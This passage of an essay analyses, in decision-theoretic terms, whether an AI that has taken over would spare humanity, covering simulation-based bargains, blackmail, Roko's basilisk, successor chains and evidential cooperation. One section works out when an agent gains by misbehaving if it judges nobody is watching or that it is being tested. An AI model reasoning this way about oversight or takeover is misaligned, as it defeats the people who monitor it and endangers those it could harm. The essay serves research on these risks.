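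The paperclip AI doesn't have to be sure of any of this. Turchin suggested that a young AI wouldn't know whether the winners would keep the promise, so it would put the chance at 50%. That would only double the reward it required. The 50% just reflects ignorance, and an AI that had studied people's record with old promises might choose a much lower figure. But if only one winner in a thousand kept the promise, those who did could make up for the rest by giving a thousand times as much. If humans win in a tenth of branches, each winner who kept the promise would give about nine millionths of what they own to preserve the Earth.

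Greenblatt thought a promise would matter only under fairly narrow assumptions, since an AI good enough at prediction could work out whether the humans who succeed would compensate it. But he saw a case for one, because an AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, before it is very good at predicting distant civilizations. If its choice at that point doesn't depend on what the successful humans will do, they have no reason to compensate it. A clear commitment made beforehand, which the AI could read and believe, might solve this problem, provided Dai is wrong about whether people can make one.

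Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought that people shouldn't commit to paying even if they could. He would promise only to think the argument over carefully once humanity was safe, and to pay if it still seemed good. Matolcsi's first reaction was that his future self would think it over with nothing at stake and conclude that he owed nothing. He suggested promising to pay unless serious new drawbacks appeared, or the costs and benefits turned out very different from how they had looked in 2024. In the end he accepted Shlegeris's main point, that nobody should promise specific actions until people understand how to deal with blackmail between parties who can't communicate.

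## When is an offer of reward a threat?

An AI that follows FDT might refuse the simulators' offer of planets even if accepting it would get the AI more paperclips. The AI may have a policy of refusing threats, and an offer from people who can switch it off if it disobeys looks a lot like a threat.

In this debate, a threat is a commitment to make someone worse off unless they do what you want, even though carrying it out would make you worse off too. That harm to yourself is why you need to commit. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out is harmful or irrational for the person who made them. A landlord who says he will let the flat to someone else if you don't pay the rent needs no commitment, because he would want to do that anyway.

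### Why refusing can pay

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who releases a computer virus only if he predicts that the agent will pay to stop it. Suppose he demands $1,000 and the virus would do $1,000,000 of damage. Once the virus is at work, a CDT agent pays because the damage would cost more than the demand. An agent that chooses by policy refuses, because the blackmailer attacks only agents that would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that their FDT agent would also refuse. Even a CDT agent would pay to bind itself to refuse if it learned in time that a blackmailer was about to steal its code.

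How well refusing works depends on who else is out there. Suppose every blackmailer threatens agents that pay, and a share *x* of them also threaten agents that refuse, and then carry out the threat. They may have misjudged the agent, or they may not care how it responds. For each blackmailer it could meet, an agent that pays loses $1,000, and one that refuses loses *x* × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is the better policy only when

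*x* < demand ÷ damage,

which here means fewer than one blackmailer in a thousand.

So FDT doesn't tell an agent to refuse every threat. Schwarz argues that FDT gives insane advice to someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, because it tells them to refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing a million dollars, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than one blackmailer in a million would ruin a known refuser. Human blackmailers don't predict people nearly that accurately, so an FDT agent would probably pay them too. It would still refuse a near-perfect predictor, even after receiving the demand. Schwarz would still object to that, for the same reason that critics object to taking the box with the bomb.

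Soares expects *x* to be very small for a superintelligence. If it gave in to anyone who seemed not to care whether threats worked, other agents would damage their own minds until they really didn't care, hide the evidence, and get what they demanded. Their stubbornness would be a response to the AI's policy, so the AI could prevent it by refusing to give in. He accepts that an AI might give in if nobody it could ever meet would exploit this, but he strongly suspects that many would.

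An agent that doesn't know *x* may have another defence. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI agent an extra goal that its owner doesn't share, and making the agent care about it as much as it cares about the owner's original goal. If someone then threatens the extra goal and the bargaining fails, the owner loses nothing important. Unlike a commitment to refuse, this doesn't harm the threatener, and nobody has to work out who has the stronger bargaining position. But the threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the extra goal. The agent must also be slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, or the threatener has no reason to target the extra one instead.

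### Copies that exist only for the test

Soares discusses a scheme that clearly fits the definition of a threat. An AI cares only about its own reward signal, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the few branches where humans win, they run a huge number of copies of the AI and give zero reward to any that try to betray them. They hope this will make the original hand over half the universe.

If the AI gives in, Soares says, its copies get about 0.5 on average. If it refuses and the humans therefore don't carry out the plan, there is one copy and it gets 1. To change the AI's mind, the humans would have to recognize that it refuses threats and still spend resources punishing it. People who defend the plan by saying it might work are admitting they would drop it if they knew it wouldn't.

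Matolcsi's offer of ten planets is different. A copy that refuses gets no planets, but it never had any, and he would normally let it retire to a server. The simulators would rather keep the planets, so they need a commitment to hand them over but not to withhold them.

Matolcsi's second scheme, for an AI that wants only to survive, is harder to classify. The AI is certain to survive if it hands over power, has a 50% chance if it just leaves people alone, and has at most a 25% chance if it harms them. He wants the AI to be better off for having been created, whatever it does, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the scheme won't count as a threat.

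| Scheme | The copy complies | The copy refuses | Nobody proposes anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's zero-reward copies | Average reward of about 0.5 | Reward of 0 | No copy, and the original gets 1 |
| Ten planets | Ten planets | A server to run on | No copy, and the original keeps the Earth |
| Survival | 100% or 50% chance of survival | At most 25% | No copy, and the original survives |

A 25% chance of survival is a gain for a simulated copy that would otherwise never exist, but the AI doesn't know whether it is the copy. Suppose there is one simulation for each real takeover, and that an AI in base reality would survive whatever it did. Suppose also that the AI wants to maximize its own chance of survival. Before anyone simulated it, that chance was 100%. Now it is at most 62.5% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) if the AI refuses, and 75% if it just leaves people alone. It returns to 100%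 only if the AI does everything the simulators ask, so to this AI the scheme looks like a threat.

The simulators have, however, made an AI better off either way if it wants as many surviving copies of itself as possible. It had one survivor before, and now expects up to 1.25 if it refuses and two if it cooperates fully.

The same distinction matters in Soares's example. Copies with zero reward lower the average but not the total, so they don't threaten an AI that adds up its rewards. The paperclip AI doesn't care how many copies of it exist, and if it refuses the ten planets, it ends up with as many paperclips as if nobody had offered the planets.

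Soares objected that an AI that cares about the experiences of its copies would treat even the ten-planet offer as a threat, because those experiences would have been better on average if nobody had made the offer. Matolcsi replied that he was dealing with AIs that want things like paperclips, and that he never threatens to destroy any. He does worry about an AI whose life is constant misery. Creating a copy of it would already be a harm, and he thinks such an AI might refuse to cooperate for that reason.

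### Worse off than what?

*Extortion and trade negotiations* tries to define the difference formally. The extorter can leave things at a default or make a threat, and the victim can then surrender or resist. The situation counts as extortion if

- the victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter, and worse than the default for the victim;
- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either dropping it or leaving things at the default;
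- the victim ends up below the default if the extorter carries it out.

Without the last condition, ordinary bargaining would qualify, because each side threatens to walk away. But the conditions depend on what counts as the default, and people disagree about that. Suppose a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. If he was photographing someone else and they happened to be in the shot, he could say that he is charging for giving up a picture he would otherwise have used. He could less plausibly say this if he waits in places where such couples meet.

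Philosophers have had the same trouble. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has looked at how a proposal changes the recipient's situation, usually compared with a baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discusses one attempt to choose baselines so that a shopkeeper who doesn't give customers goods for free isn't counted as threatening them. It also mentions a drug dealer who will stop selling to a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. Like the shopkeeper, the dealer is only declining to supply something, but the customer has come to depend on it.

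A simulated AI could see its simulators' offer of reward as a simple offer or as a threat. The simulators owe the AI nothing, and without them it wouldn't exist. But once it is running, it depends on them to keep the computer on, and they use this to get what they want.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes that the law treat a threat to do something lawful as coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person wouldn't have done the thing if he had been unable to threaten it. Suppose historians simulate AI takeovers for research and switch off each simulation after a month. Telling the AI that they will make an exception if it spares people is an offer, because they would have switched it off anyway. Matolcsi's simulators, however, wouldn't have created the AI if they couldn't influence it. By Elhauge's test, their threat to switch it off is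 contrived, even though the AI is no worse off than if it had never existed.

One commenter suggested comparing policies instead. A proposal is extortion if the target does better by being known never to respond to such proposals, and trade if it does better by being known to respond. By this test, the offer of ten planets is a trade for a paperclip AI that expects to gain on average, but extortion for an AI that cares about its own chance of survival, since the most that AI can get by responding is what it would have had if nobody had simulated it.

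But being known to refuse helps that AI only if the simulators would then leave it alone. If they test every kind of AI they can think of, including those that refuse, *x* is close to 1 and the AI should cooperate even if it considers the scheme a threat. The AI would have to judge whether the simulators would keep running tests that never worked.

Any test based on what the other party would have done anyway also gives threateners a reason to change what they want. Someone who has made himself enjoy cruelty can say he would have hurt you regardless and is offering to stop for a fee.

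### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat in this debate goes the other way, from a future AI to the people who might create it. A user called Roko described it on the forum LessWrong in July 2010. He imagined an AI built to do what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI would therefore want to exist as soon as possible. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he suggested that it might punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing it. If people expected this, they would give more. He thought the most likely targets were people who had heard the argument, which is why others named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

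Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, other websites presented his post as an appeal for donations and assumed that LessWrong's users believed it, though most of those who replied had rejected it. LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, encouraged this impression by deleting the post and banning the subject for several years. He later said he had thought Roko was wrong, but objected to people publishing ideas they believed to be dangerous.

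An example on LessWrong illustrates the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob doesn't exist yet, but Alice has read his program. The deal is that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob follows CDT, Alice can see from his program that he won't follow through, because nothing he does later can change what she left him. If he follows a theory like FDT, he may carry out the threat, because she was responding to an accurate model of what he would do.

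This is the repayment argument with punishment in place of reward, and it needs the same dependence condition. Nobody has read the program of a future superintelligence. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that, to his knowledge, no one on Earth knew how to get themselves blackmailed this way, even if they tried. A person who merely imagines a vengeful AI will imagine the same one, and donate the same amount, whether or not the real AI would punish her, so punishing her would only waste the AI's resources. The AI would do best if people feared it and it then did nothing. Someone who could predict the AI accurately could instead protect herself by refusing, since the AI would then have had no reason to threaten her.

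*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the usual reasons for dismissing this kind of extortion are inconclusive, and that the idea may already have influenced people. It may well have influenced some, since people can act on baseless fears. But if their fear comes from the argument and not from a prediction of what the AI will do, it gives the AI no reason to punish anyone.

### Rewards for helpers

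In a milder version of Roko's scenario, the AI rewards the people who helped to create it. Yudkowsky's rule was to accept mutually beneficial deals like this and ignore blackmail, though he would leave the deals to a friendly AI. The rule resolves the moral objection to Roko's AI, but once the AI exists, giving rewards uses up its resources just as punishing people does. A CDT agent wouldn't give the rewards. An FDT agent would give them only if its helpers had been able to distinguish it from an AI that let them expect a reward and then gave them nothing.

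Under the repayment formula, predicting the AI's conduct even slightly better than chance would be enough to justify a small reward, but the AI would owe nothing to helpers who couldn't predict its conduct at all.

Most rewards for helping to build something don't depend on any of this. As one commenter pointed out, people who buy shares in an AI company expect a return because the law enforces their rights. Builders could also design an AI to want to reward them, and they could design one to punish everyone else too. Another commenter pointed out that people who feared somebody was about to build such an AI might build it first so that it wouldn't punish them. But the commenter saw no strong reason to think anyone would start.

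Whether the milder version is an offer again depends on the baseline. Suppose a paperclip AI will kill everyone except those who helped build it. Someone who is sure that others will build it anyway would see helping as a way to stay alive. But if everyone were known to ignore such promises, nobody would build the AI for the sake of the reward, and people as a group would be safer. The AI is therefore extorting them, by the test that compares policies. An AI would not be extorting anyone by this test if it gave its helpers an extra planet and left everyone else at least as well off as if it had never existed.

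## Is treating creators well evidence about how others will act?

An AI that has taken over will probably want to build a successor smarter than itself. Once it does, it will be at the mercy of a mind it made, as its own creators were. If the successor is likely to reason as the AI does, then the AI's decision to spare its creators is some evidence that the successor will spare the AI. This holds even if nobody is simulating the AI or has promised it anything.

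Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of whatever it values by sparing its creators, and gains 1,000 units if its successor spares it. It puts the chance that its successor will spare it at 0.50 if it destroys its creators and 0.60 if it spares them. For an EDT agent, sparing them then has an expected gain of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units, against a loss of 1. In general, such an agent should spare its creators when *dB* > *c*, where *d* is the difference between the two probabilities, *B* is the benefit of being spared and *c* is the loss from sparing them. In this example, *d* only has to be above one in a thousand.

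Sparing its creators doesn't change how an AI's successor reasons, but a CDT agent can still have reason to spare them, because the successor might find out what it did. Imagine a long line of AIs, each of which built the next, and suppose they all follow one rule: spare your creator if it kept this rule, and otherwise take everything it has. An AI that breaks the rule saves 1 unit and later loses 1,000. Punishing a rule-breaker requires no sacrifice, since the punisher keeps the unit it would have given up by sparing it. So a CDT agent that expects the others to follow the rule has reason to follow it too.

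An AI would have just as good a reason to destroy its creators if it belonged to a line of AIs in which none spared its creator. The rule also fails if everyone knows which AI will be the last. That AI has no successor to fear, so it won't spare its creator. Its creator can foresee this and gains nothing by sparing its own creator, and the same reasoning applies back to the first AI, which has no reason to spare the humans.

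### A planet for a planet

The figure of 1,000 overstates the strength of the argument for the paperclip AI. If the successor treats the AI as the AI treated people, it will leave the AI one planet and take the rest. The AI has then given up one planet to become 10 percentage points more likely to keep one, an expected gain of only 0.1 planets. Even with perfect correlation, an AI that values each additional planet equally would only break even.

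An AI that values each extra planet less than the last does much better. If it has the square-root values used earlier and a billion planets, becoming 10 percentage points more likely to keep one planet instead of none is worth more than 6,000 times what it loses by giving one up. The chain of successors therefore gives an AI a reason to treat its creators well if it wants to survive or to keep a little of what it has. The paperclip AI has to look beyond its own line of successors for a reason of this kind.

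### Distant agents

If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains many agents that reason much as this AI does. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that such an agent should help the others, because if it does, that is evidence that they help it too. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality". Superrationality is the view that two rational thinkers who face the same problem will reach the same answer, and should choose with that in mind.

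Some distant agents presumably care whether evolved creatures survive. By sparing the humans, the paperclip AI does something those agents value, and learns that they are slightly more likely to make paperclips. If there are a million such agents, and the chance that each turns a planet into paperclips rises by one in 100,000, the AI expects ten planets' worth of paperclips in return for the one planet it gave up.

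But the AI's choice is also evidence about other paperclip AIs, which will almost certainly choose as it does. If it cares about paperclips everywhere, it has to count the planet that each of them would lose by sparing. So the size of the universe cancels out, and the result depends on the number of potential helpers per AI like this one. If there are 100, and each could provide one planet's worth of paperclips, sparing produces a net gain in paperclips when 100 × *d* > 1, or when *d* is above 1%.

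DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that an agent's choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. If so, the AI's choice gives it strong evidence about whether other paperclip AIs will give up planets, but hardly any about what it will receive in return. He thinks this undermines ECL for humans and early AIs, and probably for superintelligences too.

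### Objections to the idea itself

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of common objections with replies, admits that ECL seems weird. It replies that ECL only combines two ideas that many people already find plausible: that the world is very large, and that you should cooperate with a near-copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma. It also denies that ECL relies on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, since neither idea is especially unlikely.

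A sceptic can reply that nobody meets near-copies, so intuitions about them are poorly trained. The defenders offer other cases against CDT, including one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which you must choose between two bets on the claim that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 has the better payoff whatever the past was like, so Ahmed argues that a CDT agent must take it. But if the past determines what people do, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

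One commenter saw no difficulty, because taking Bet 2 makes Bob's statement true. That is a sensible way to bet, but it assumes your choice can settle the past, which a CDT agent isn't supposed to assume. FDT doesn't clearly support ECL either. An agent following FDT should cooperate with exact copies of itself, but the theory has no agreed formal statement, so it's unclear how far this extends to agents that are only similar.

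Another commenter worried about an AI that is unsure whether its choice counts as evidence in this way. Suppose it gives that view a 10% chance. If the view is right, so many distant agents are involved that the value of some act could lie anywhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. If the view is wrong, the act is worth 10²⁰. The act's expected value could then be anything between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, a range so wide that the ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ makes almost no difference. An AI that took ECL seriously could end up with no idea whether sparing people was good.

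### What the AI already knows

Suppose the AI reads its successor's code and concludes that the successor will spare it with a probability of 0.55. That probability is now the same whether or not the AI spares its own creators, instead of 0.60 if it does and 0.50 if it doesn't, so sparing them gains it nothing. The same thing can happen if the AI examines its own motives. In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion works by producing a craving, a smoker who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking provides no more. An AI that can see its own motives may likewise learn nothing more from acting on them.

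A comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL) contrasts this odd kind of cooperation with an ordinary acausal deal, in which each side wants to know as much as possible about the other so it can check that the other is cooperating. ECL requires no such check, and knowing more about the other side seems to undermine it.

In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld considers a version of this problem while asking whether humans should cooperate with AIs. A superintelligence might know so much about how people behave that it has no need to cooperate to make their cooperation more likely. He replies that it should commit itself before it finds out. It will probably think about superrationality before it knows enough about how minds evolve to estimate what share of humans across the multiverse cooperate. This is a fair answer for distant strangers, who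 would take a long time to study, but it is less convincing for a successor, because the AI writes the successor's code itself.

### Strong and weak agents

Oesterheld also expects human choices to correlate less with those of AIs than with those of other evolved minds, because engineers design AIs. He still concludes that people should try to cooperate with AIs. Lukas Finnveden devoted one post to ECL with AI in his series on the subject, which begins with *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). The *Overview* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also lists a post on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs. The important resemblance for the paperclip AI's decision is to other AIs that have just taken over, and it probably resembles them more closely than humans resemble AIs.

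Its position may still differ from theirs, because the AI gains from a successor's mercy only if a successor ever has power over it, and an AI that learned to control its successors would never be in that position. If the chance of losing control is *m*, the expected gain in the first example becomes *m* × 0.10 × 1,000, which exceeds the loss of 1 only when *m* is above 1%. One reader of Andrew Critch's work on norms among distant civilizations argued more broadly that the more powerful an agent is, the less it gains from cooperation, and that an agent that knew it was all-powerful would gain nothing. That reader thought uncertainty about who else is out there would weaken this effect, but saw no reason to expect it to cancel the effect exactly.

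An updateless AI might ignore its present strength and choose as if it didn't yet know whether it would be the creator or the creation. Other AIs might not care what anyone else chooses. Oesterheld mentions wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. Such an AI may have little interest in what happens elsewhere in the multiverse.

### The first creators in the line

Humans were made by natural selection, which isn't a mind, so they have never had to decide whether to spare their creator. The rule in the line of AIs, "Spare your creator if it kept this rule," therefore doesn't cover humans, who never had a chance to keep or break it. The AI could decide that humans don't count, take the Earth, and expect its successor to agree that it hadn't broken the rule.

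But if the AI doesn't spare the humans, it risks losing 1,000 to save 1, because the successor might read the rule more broadly. It should therefore spare them if it thinks the chance of a broader reading is more than one in a thousand.

ECL has a similar gap. On Oesterheld's account, helping others benefits an agent through ECL only if they cooperate on the same basis, and few humans have heard of the idea. The AI's reason for sparing people would then have to be that distant agents care about them, not that the people had earned it.

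### Handing over the keys

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked when creators should hand their world to minds they had made. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an AI that tries to do what people want.

His example is deliberately implausible. People simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than their own. They then show its members the real world and "hand them the keys". The newcomers would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than people, so they would be better able to deal with any AI they built. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive somebody else's, and none would have to accept the 10% chance of extinction.

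But a selfish civilization would keep its own world and still accept another. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilization first, and freeing it only if it would hand over control in the same circumstances. If one in ten civilizations would, the creators would have to test about ten to find one.

He thinks that even a CDT agent could accept the arrangement, because a civilization that is considering it may be inside someone else's test. Suppose it thinks this has probability *p*. Count control of a world as 1, and suppose the civilization gives no value to what its successors do. If it hands over control, it gains 1 if it is inside a test and nothing if it isn't. If it refuses, it gets nothing inside the test, and a 90% chance of keeping its world outside. Handing over is better when

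*p* > 0.9 × (1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 47%. If every civilization frees exactly one other, half of them start out inside, and *p* is 50%. So the trade is just worthwhile for a completely selfish civilization, and easily worthwhile for one that would be fairly happy with what its successors did.

A civilization that passes this test has shown how it would treat minds it creates, but not how it would treat its own creators, who will be at its mercy as soon as they give it control. Christiano was mainly asking whether people would approve of what their successors did with the distant stars. Creators who also wanted to survive would have to test separately whether the civilization would spare them.

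### Can anyone predict who would pass?

A commenter thought the test would be about as hard as making an AI share human goals. A simulation has less computing power than the world running it, so if the creators simulated everything perfectly, including the simulations that the simulated civilization ran, they could pass control only to smaller and smaller civilizations. They would have to stop early and guess the rest, and people understand very little about how alien societies would behave. The definition is also circular, because a civilization passes if it would free others that would pass.

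The reply was that creators who can rerun evolution can also run many experiments. They could watch what many groups do under many conditions, fake the results of huge computations, and recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions. Simulating a person who believes she has seen the result of a huge computation takes roughly as much computing power as simulating her brain. The reply to the circularity objection was that anyone observing the aliens could see whether they were trying to build such a scheme.

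This seems a good answer to the problem of computing power. It is weaker against deception, which the defender also mentioned, because the aliens might realize where they are and behave well until someone lets them out.

The commenter also pictured the arrangement as a graph in which each civilization is a point. Lines, each with a probability, lead from it to the other civilizations it might hand control to and to endings such as extinction or an AI that shares its makers' goals. This kind of graph is called a Markov chain. Handing control to just any civilization is a bad policy, because control soon reaches civilizations that care about none of the others. The commenter suggested looking for a group of civilizations that are easy to recognize without a detailed simulation and that mostly pass control to one another when they can't solve the problem themselves.

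Suppose each member has a 30% chance of reaching a good ending, a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of passing control on. If control always stays in the group, the chance of a good ending is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If half the handovers go to outsiders who always end badly, the chance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3), or about 43%. So the group's success depends heavily on how well its members can recognize each other.

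### Norms that distant civilizations could share

Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that people who think about distant civilizations worry too much about deals with particular partners. He thinks asking which norms nearly all civilizations could agree on would be more useful. The civilizations needn't simulate each other to find out, he argues, because each can reason about what the others would conclude.

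This sounds circular, but he points to a result in logic, Payor's lemma, to show that it needn't be. Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps some norm, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". Suppose each agent keeps the norm if it can prove that □*x* → *x*, that is, that a proof of everyone's keeping it would guarantee that they do. Then:

1. If *x* is true, □*x* → *x* is true as well.
2. So a proof of *x* yields a proof of □*x* → *x*.
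3. Given such a proof, everyone keeps the norm. Together with step 2, this shows that □*x* → *x*.
4. Step 3 is itself a proof of □*x* → *x*, so everyone keeps the norm.

The lemma shows that agents of this kind can agree without an endless regress of "I will if you will". It doesn't determine what they will agree on, and it would apply equally well to a norm of destroying one's creators.

Critch's own candidates are norms about boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. The norm is to get the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing. He suggests that alien civilizations should get our consent before they visit. An AI that took the Earth apart would violate this norm about as badly as possible. But he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms, and he says the norms don't solve AI safety.

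One reader asked how far the respect owed to one's makers would extend. Our ancestors had complete power over whether we would exist, and many of them valued monogamy. If they valued it only because it limited disease, people with modern medicine can cooperate with them without practising it, but if they valued it for itself, we might have to keep practising it. An AI that wanted to cooperate with its creators would likewise have to work out which things they valued for themselves and which only as a means to something else, although their wish not to die is an easy case.

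### What would everyone say?

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch proposes a way to look for such norms. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to think of it. Critch asks what beings from every kind of successful civilization would say if they had to call an act "good" or "bad" and were all trying to give the same answer. "Bad" here means only that the act counts against a plan that includes it, so there can still be exceptions.

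His example is stealing. Any society needs fairly stable expectations about who controls what, so the case for "stealing is bad" is short and easy to find, while the case for "stealing is good" needs elaborate assumptions. Everyone can see this difference and expect others to see it, so they converge on "bad". He says it is also bad for one civilization to destroy another, and good for AIs and humans to treat each other with respect and kindness.

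The same method applies to creators. A civilization that expects its creations to destroy it will build them late, or not at all, and will devote a lot of resources to guarding against them. That is a short argument for "destroying your creators is bad", and it applies to every generation of a long line. The opposite argument is that an AI grows faster if it leaves its creators nothing, but it would gain less than a billionth of what it could own.

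A comment on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* shows how this inference could fail. Someone who steals only from outsiders may think that the question of whether stealing is bad combines two questions. If they are asked separately, the commenter argues, the natural answers might be that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. An AI could similarly distinguish creators who wished it well from creators who would have switched it off. Another commenter doubts that advanced agents would use a concept like stealing. The concept of a creator may be no more universal, since an AI that improves itself gradually might never create anything it regarded as separate from itself.

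Even if the answer is clear, the AI may not act on it. Critch stresses that a civilization can recognize a norm and still break it. When a reader asked how to use the concept, Critch said it was one consideration among others. He thinks following such norms makes an agent easier for others to trust. That matters to an AI that expects to meet other agents, but the paperclip AI may believe it has no equals within reach.

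### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks a superintelligence built by humans would probably have equals or superiors somewhere. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos, which might be simulators, distant superintelligences or gods. He argues that if they have agreed on norms, humans have both moral and selfish reasons to respect those norms. He wants people to build a superintelligence that would be a good citizen of this larger society. Bostrom (2022), *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, had suggested more specifically that people may want a superintelligence to cherish its parents and look after them in their old age, though "a little might go a long way".

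People might want that from their AI, but this doesn't show that the host wants it. The host could still influence the paperclip AI without reaching it, by controlling places the AI cares about and treating them according to how it expects the AI to behave. But Bostrom notes that an agent's selfish reasons for following the norms may depend on ignorance, and could disappear once it knows more about its own situation. He also suspects that a good cosmic citizen wouldn't approach the matter as a hard-headed maximizer, so an AI that spared its creators only after calculating that it would benefit might not qualify.

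*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions: that advanced AIs would have motives of the right kind, that aliens would be rational and expand through space, and that such different minds would come to think alike.

Even if a host with shared norms exists, its members might not side with humans. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs whose makers failed to give them the intended goals. He says that if such failures usually produce the same goal, the host may prefer that humans fail in the same way, because it would gain another member that shares its goal. Many of its members might have destroyed their own creators, and they would have little reason to support a norm against doing so.

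## Should an agent behave as though it is watched when it may not be?

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit each time it behaves well, and that when it misbehaves it loses 20 units if somebody is watching and nothing if nobody is. Let *p* be the chance that somebody is watching. The expected loss from misbehaving is 20*p*, so a selfish agent should behave well when 20*p* > 1, or when *p* is above 5%.

The agent could adopt one of three policies. It could behave well only when somebody is probably watching, always behave as if somebody were watching, or behave the same either way because its reasons for behaving well don't depend on being watched.

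If "probably" means more than half the time, behaving well only when probably watched is a mistake even for a selfish agent. At *p* = 30%, misbehaving saves it 1 but loses it 6 on average. Always behaving as if watched is also a mistake for a selfish agent when *p* is below 5%. At 1%, it gives up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.2, and when it is sure it's alone, it gives up 1 and avoids no loss.

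A selfish agent has a better reason to behave well all the time if it is bad at telling when it's alone. Suppose it gains 1 by misbehaving but is penalized 20 if somebody is watching, so it should behave well whenever the chance of being watched is above 5%. Suppose also that somebody watches half the time and the agent judges this correctly in 90% of cases. When it thinks nobody is there, it still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so it should behave well. If its accuracy improves to 99%, that chance falls to 1%, and it should misbehave whenever it seems to be alone. Raising the penalty to 200 would lower the threshold to 0.5%, so it should behave well again. But no finite penalty is enough if the agent can become sure enough that it's alone.

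If an agent cares about the people it would harm, and avoiding that harm is worth *v* to it, it should behave well when *v* + 20*p* > 1. At *v* = 0.5, the threshold for *p* falls to 2.5%. At any *v* above 1, the agent behaves well even when it is certain that nobody is watching.

But this concern depends on the victims being real. If *r* is the probability that they are, the condition becomes

*rv* + 20*p* > 1.

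An agent that thinks it is being tested will usually raise *p*, because testers watch, and lower *r*, because the people in tests are usually invented. The same belief can therefore make a selfish agent behave better and a caring agent behave worse.

### Advice for people who may be simulated

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, works out what people should do if they might be simulated. He imagines a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for the amusement of one guest from the future. The simulation lasts one night and contains only the people in the building. A simulated guest who wants to live as long as possible should discourage anyone from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time. She has no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because she will never retire and the simulation does not include Ethiopia.

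Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson argues that even a modest chance of living in a simulation should influence what people do. He reasons that many simulations will end early, so people should live more for today. Simulators may save computing power by running distant people as crude programs, so people should care less about strangers. They should also try to take part in pivotal events and keep famous people interested in them, since the simulators may be playing those famous people.

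Hanson suggests that if the simulators want entertainment, people should be dramatic, which could include being funny, heroic, outrageous and violent. If the simulators like to play a moral God who punishes and rewards people for how they lived, people should live praiseworthy lives, though he doubts that anyone who plays God would put much emphasis on humility. So in his account, being watched gives people one fairly direct reason to be good and several reasons to behave in other ways.

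Others on the mailing list where Hanson first shared the essay were doubtful. Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in it and complained that such speculations depend heavily on what the simulators want. Mark Walker pointed out that experimenters might want to see how people behave when they don't suspect anything, in which case people ought to act as if they weren't simulated. Bostrom told New Scientist (2002) that anyone who started to change their life because of the idea would be "a mad loony".

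Hanson bases his guess about what the simulators want on the simulations that people already make, most of which are stories and games. That evidence can reasonably shift a decision, but he gives no figures, and plausible ones suggest that the shift is small. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that she is simulated, and that half of all simulations like hers would stop before she retires. Her savings are then worth 10% less to her. If she also thinks that half of the distant strangers in a simulation would be crude programs, she should give 10% less weight to helping people far away. She should still send her money abroad if it would do at least about 11% more good there than at home.

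The advice about pleasing the simulators is weaker still, because some of it conflicts. Violence may entertain one simulator and offend another, and the woman has little idea which kind is more common. But she can predict how her neighbours and the police will respond to violence. Ordinary conduct therefore remains her best policy in nearly every decision. This is a weak defence of morality, though, because it only supports what she already had reason to do, so a selfish person will go on being selfish.

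### Models that notice a test

Unlike the woman, today's AI systems are often watched and can guess what their watchers want. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean an AI system's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

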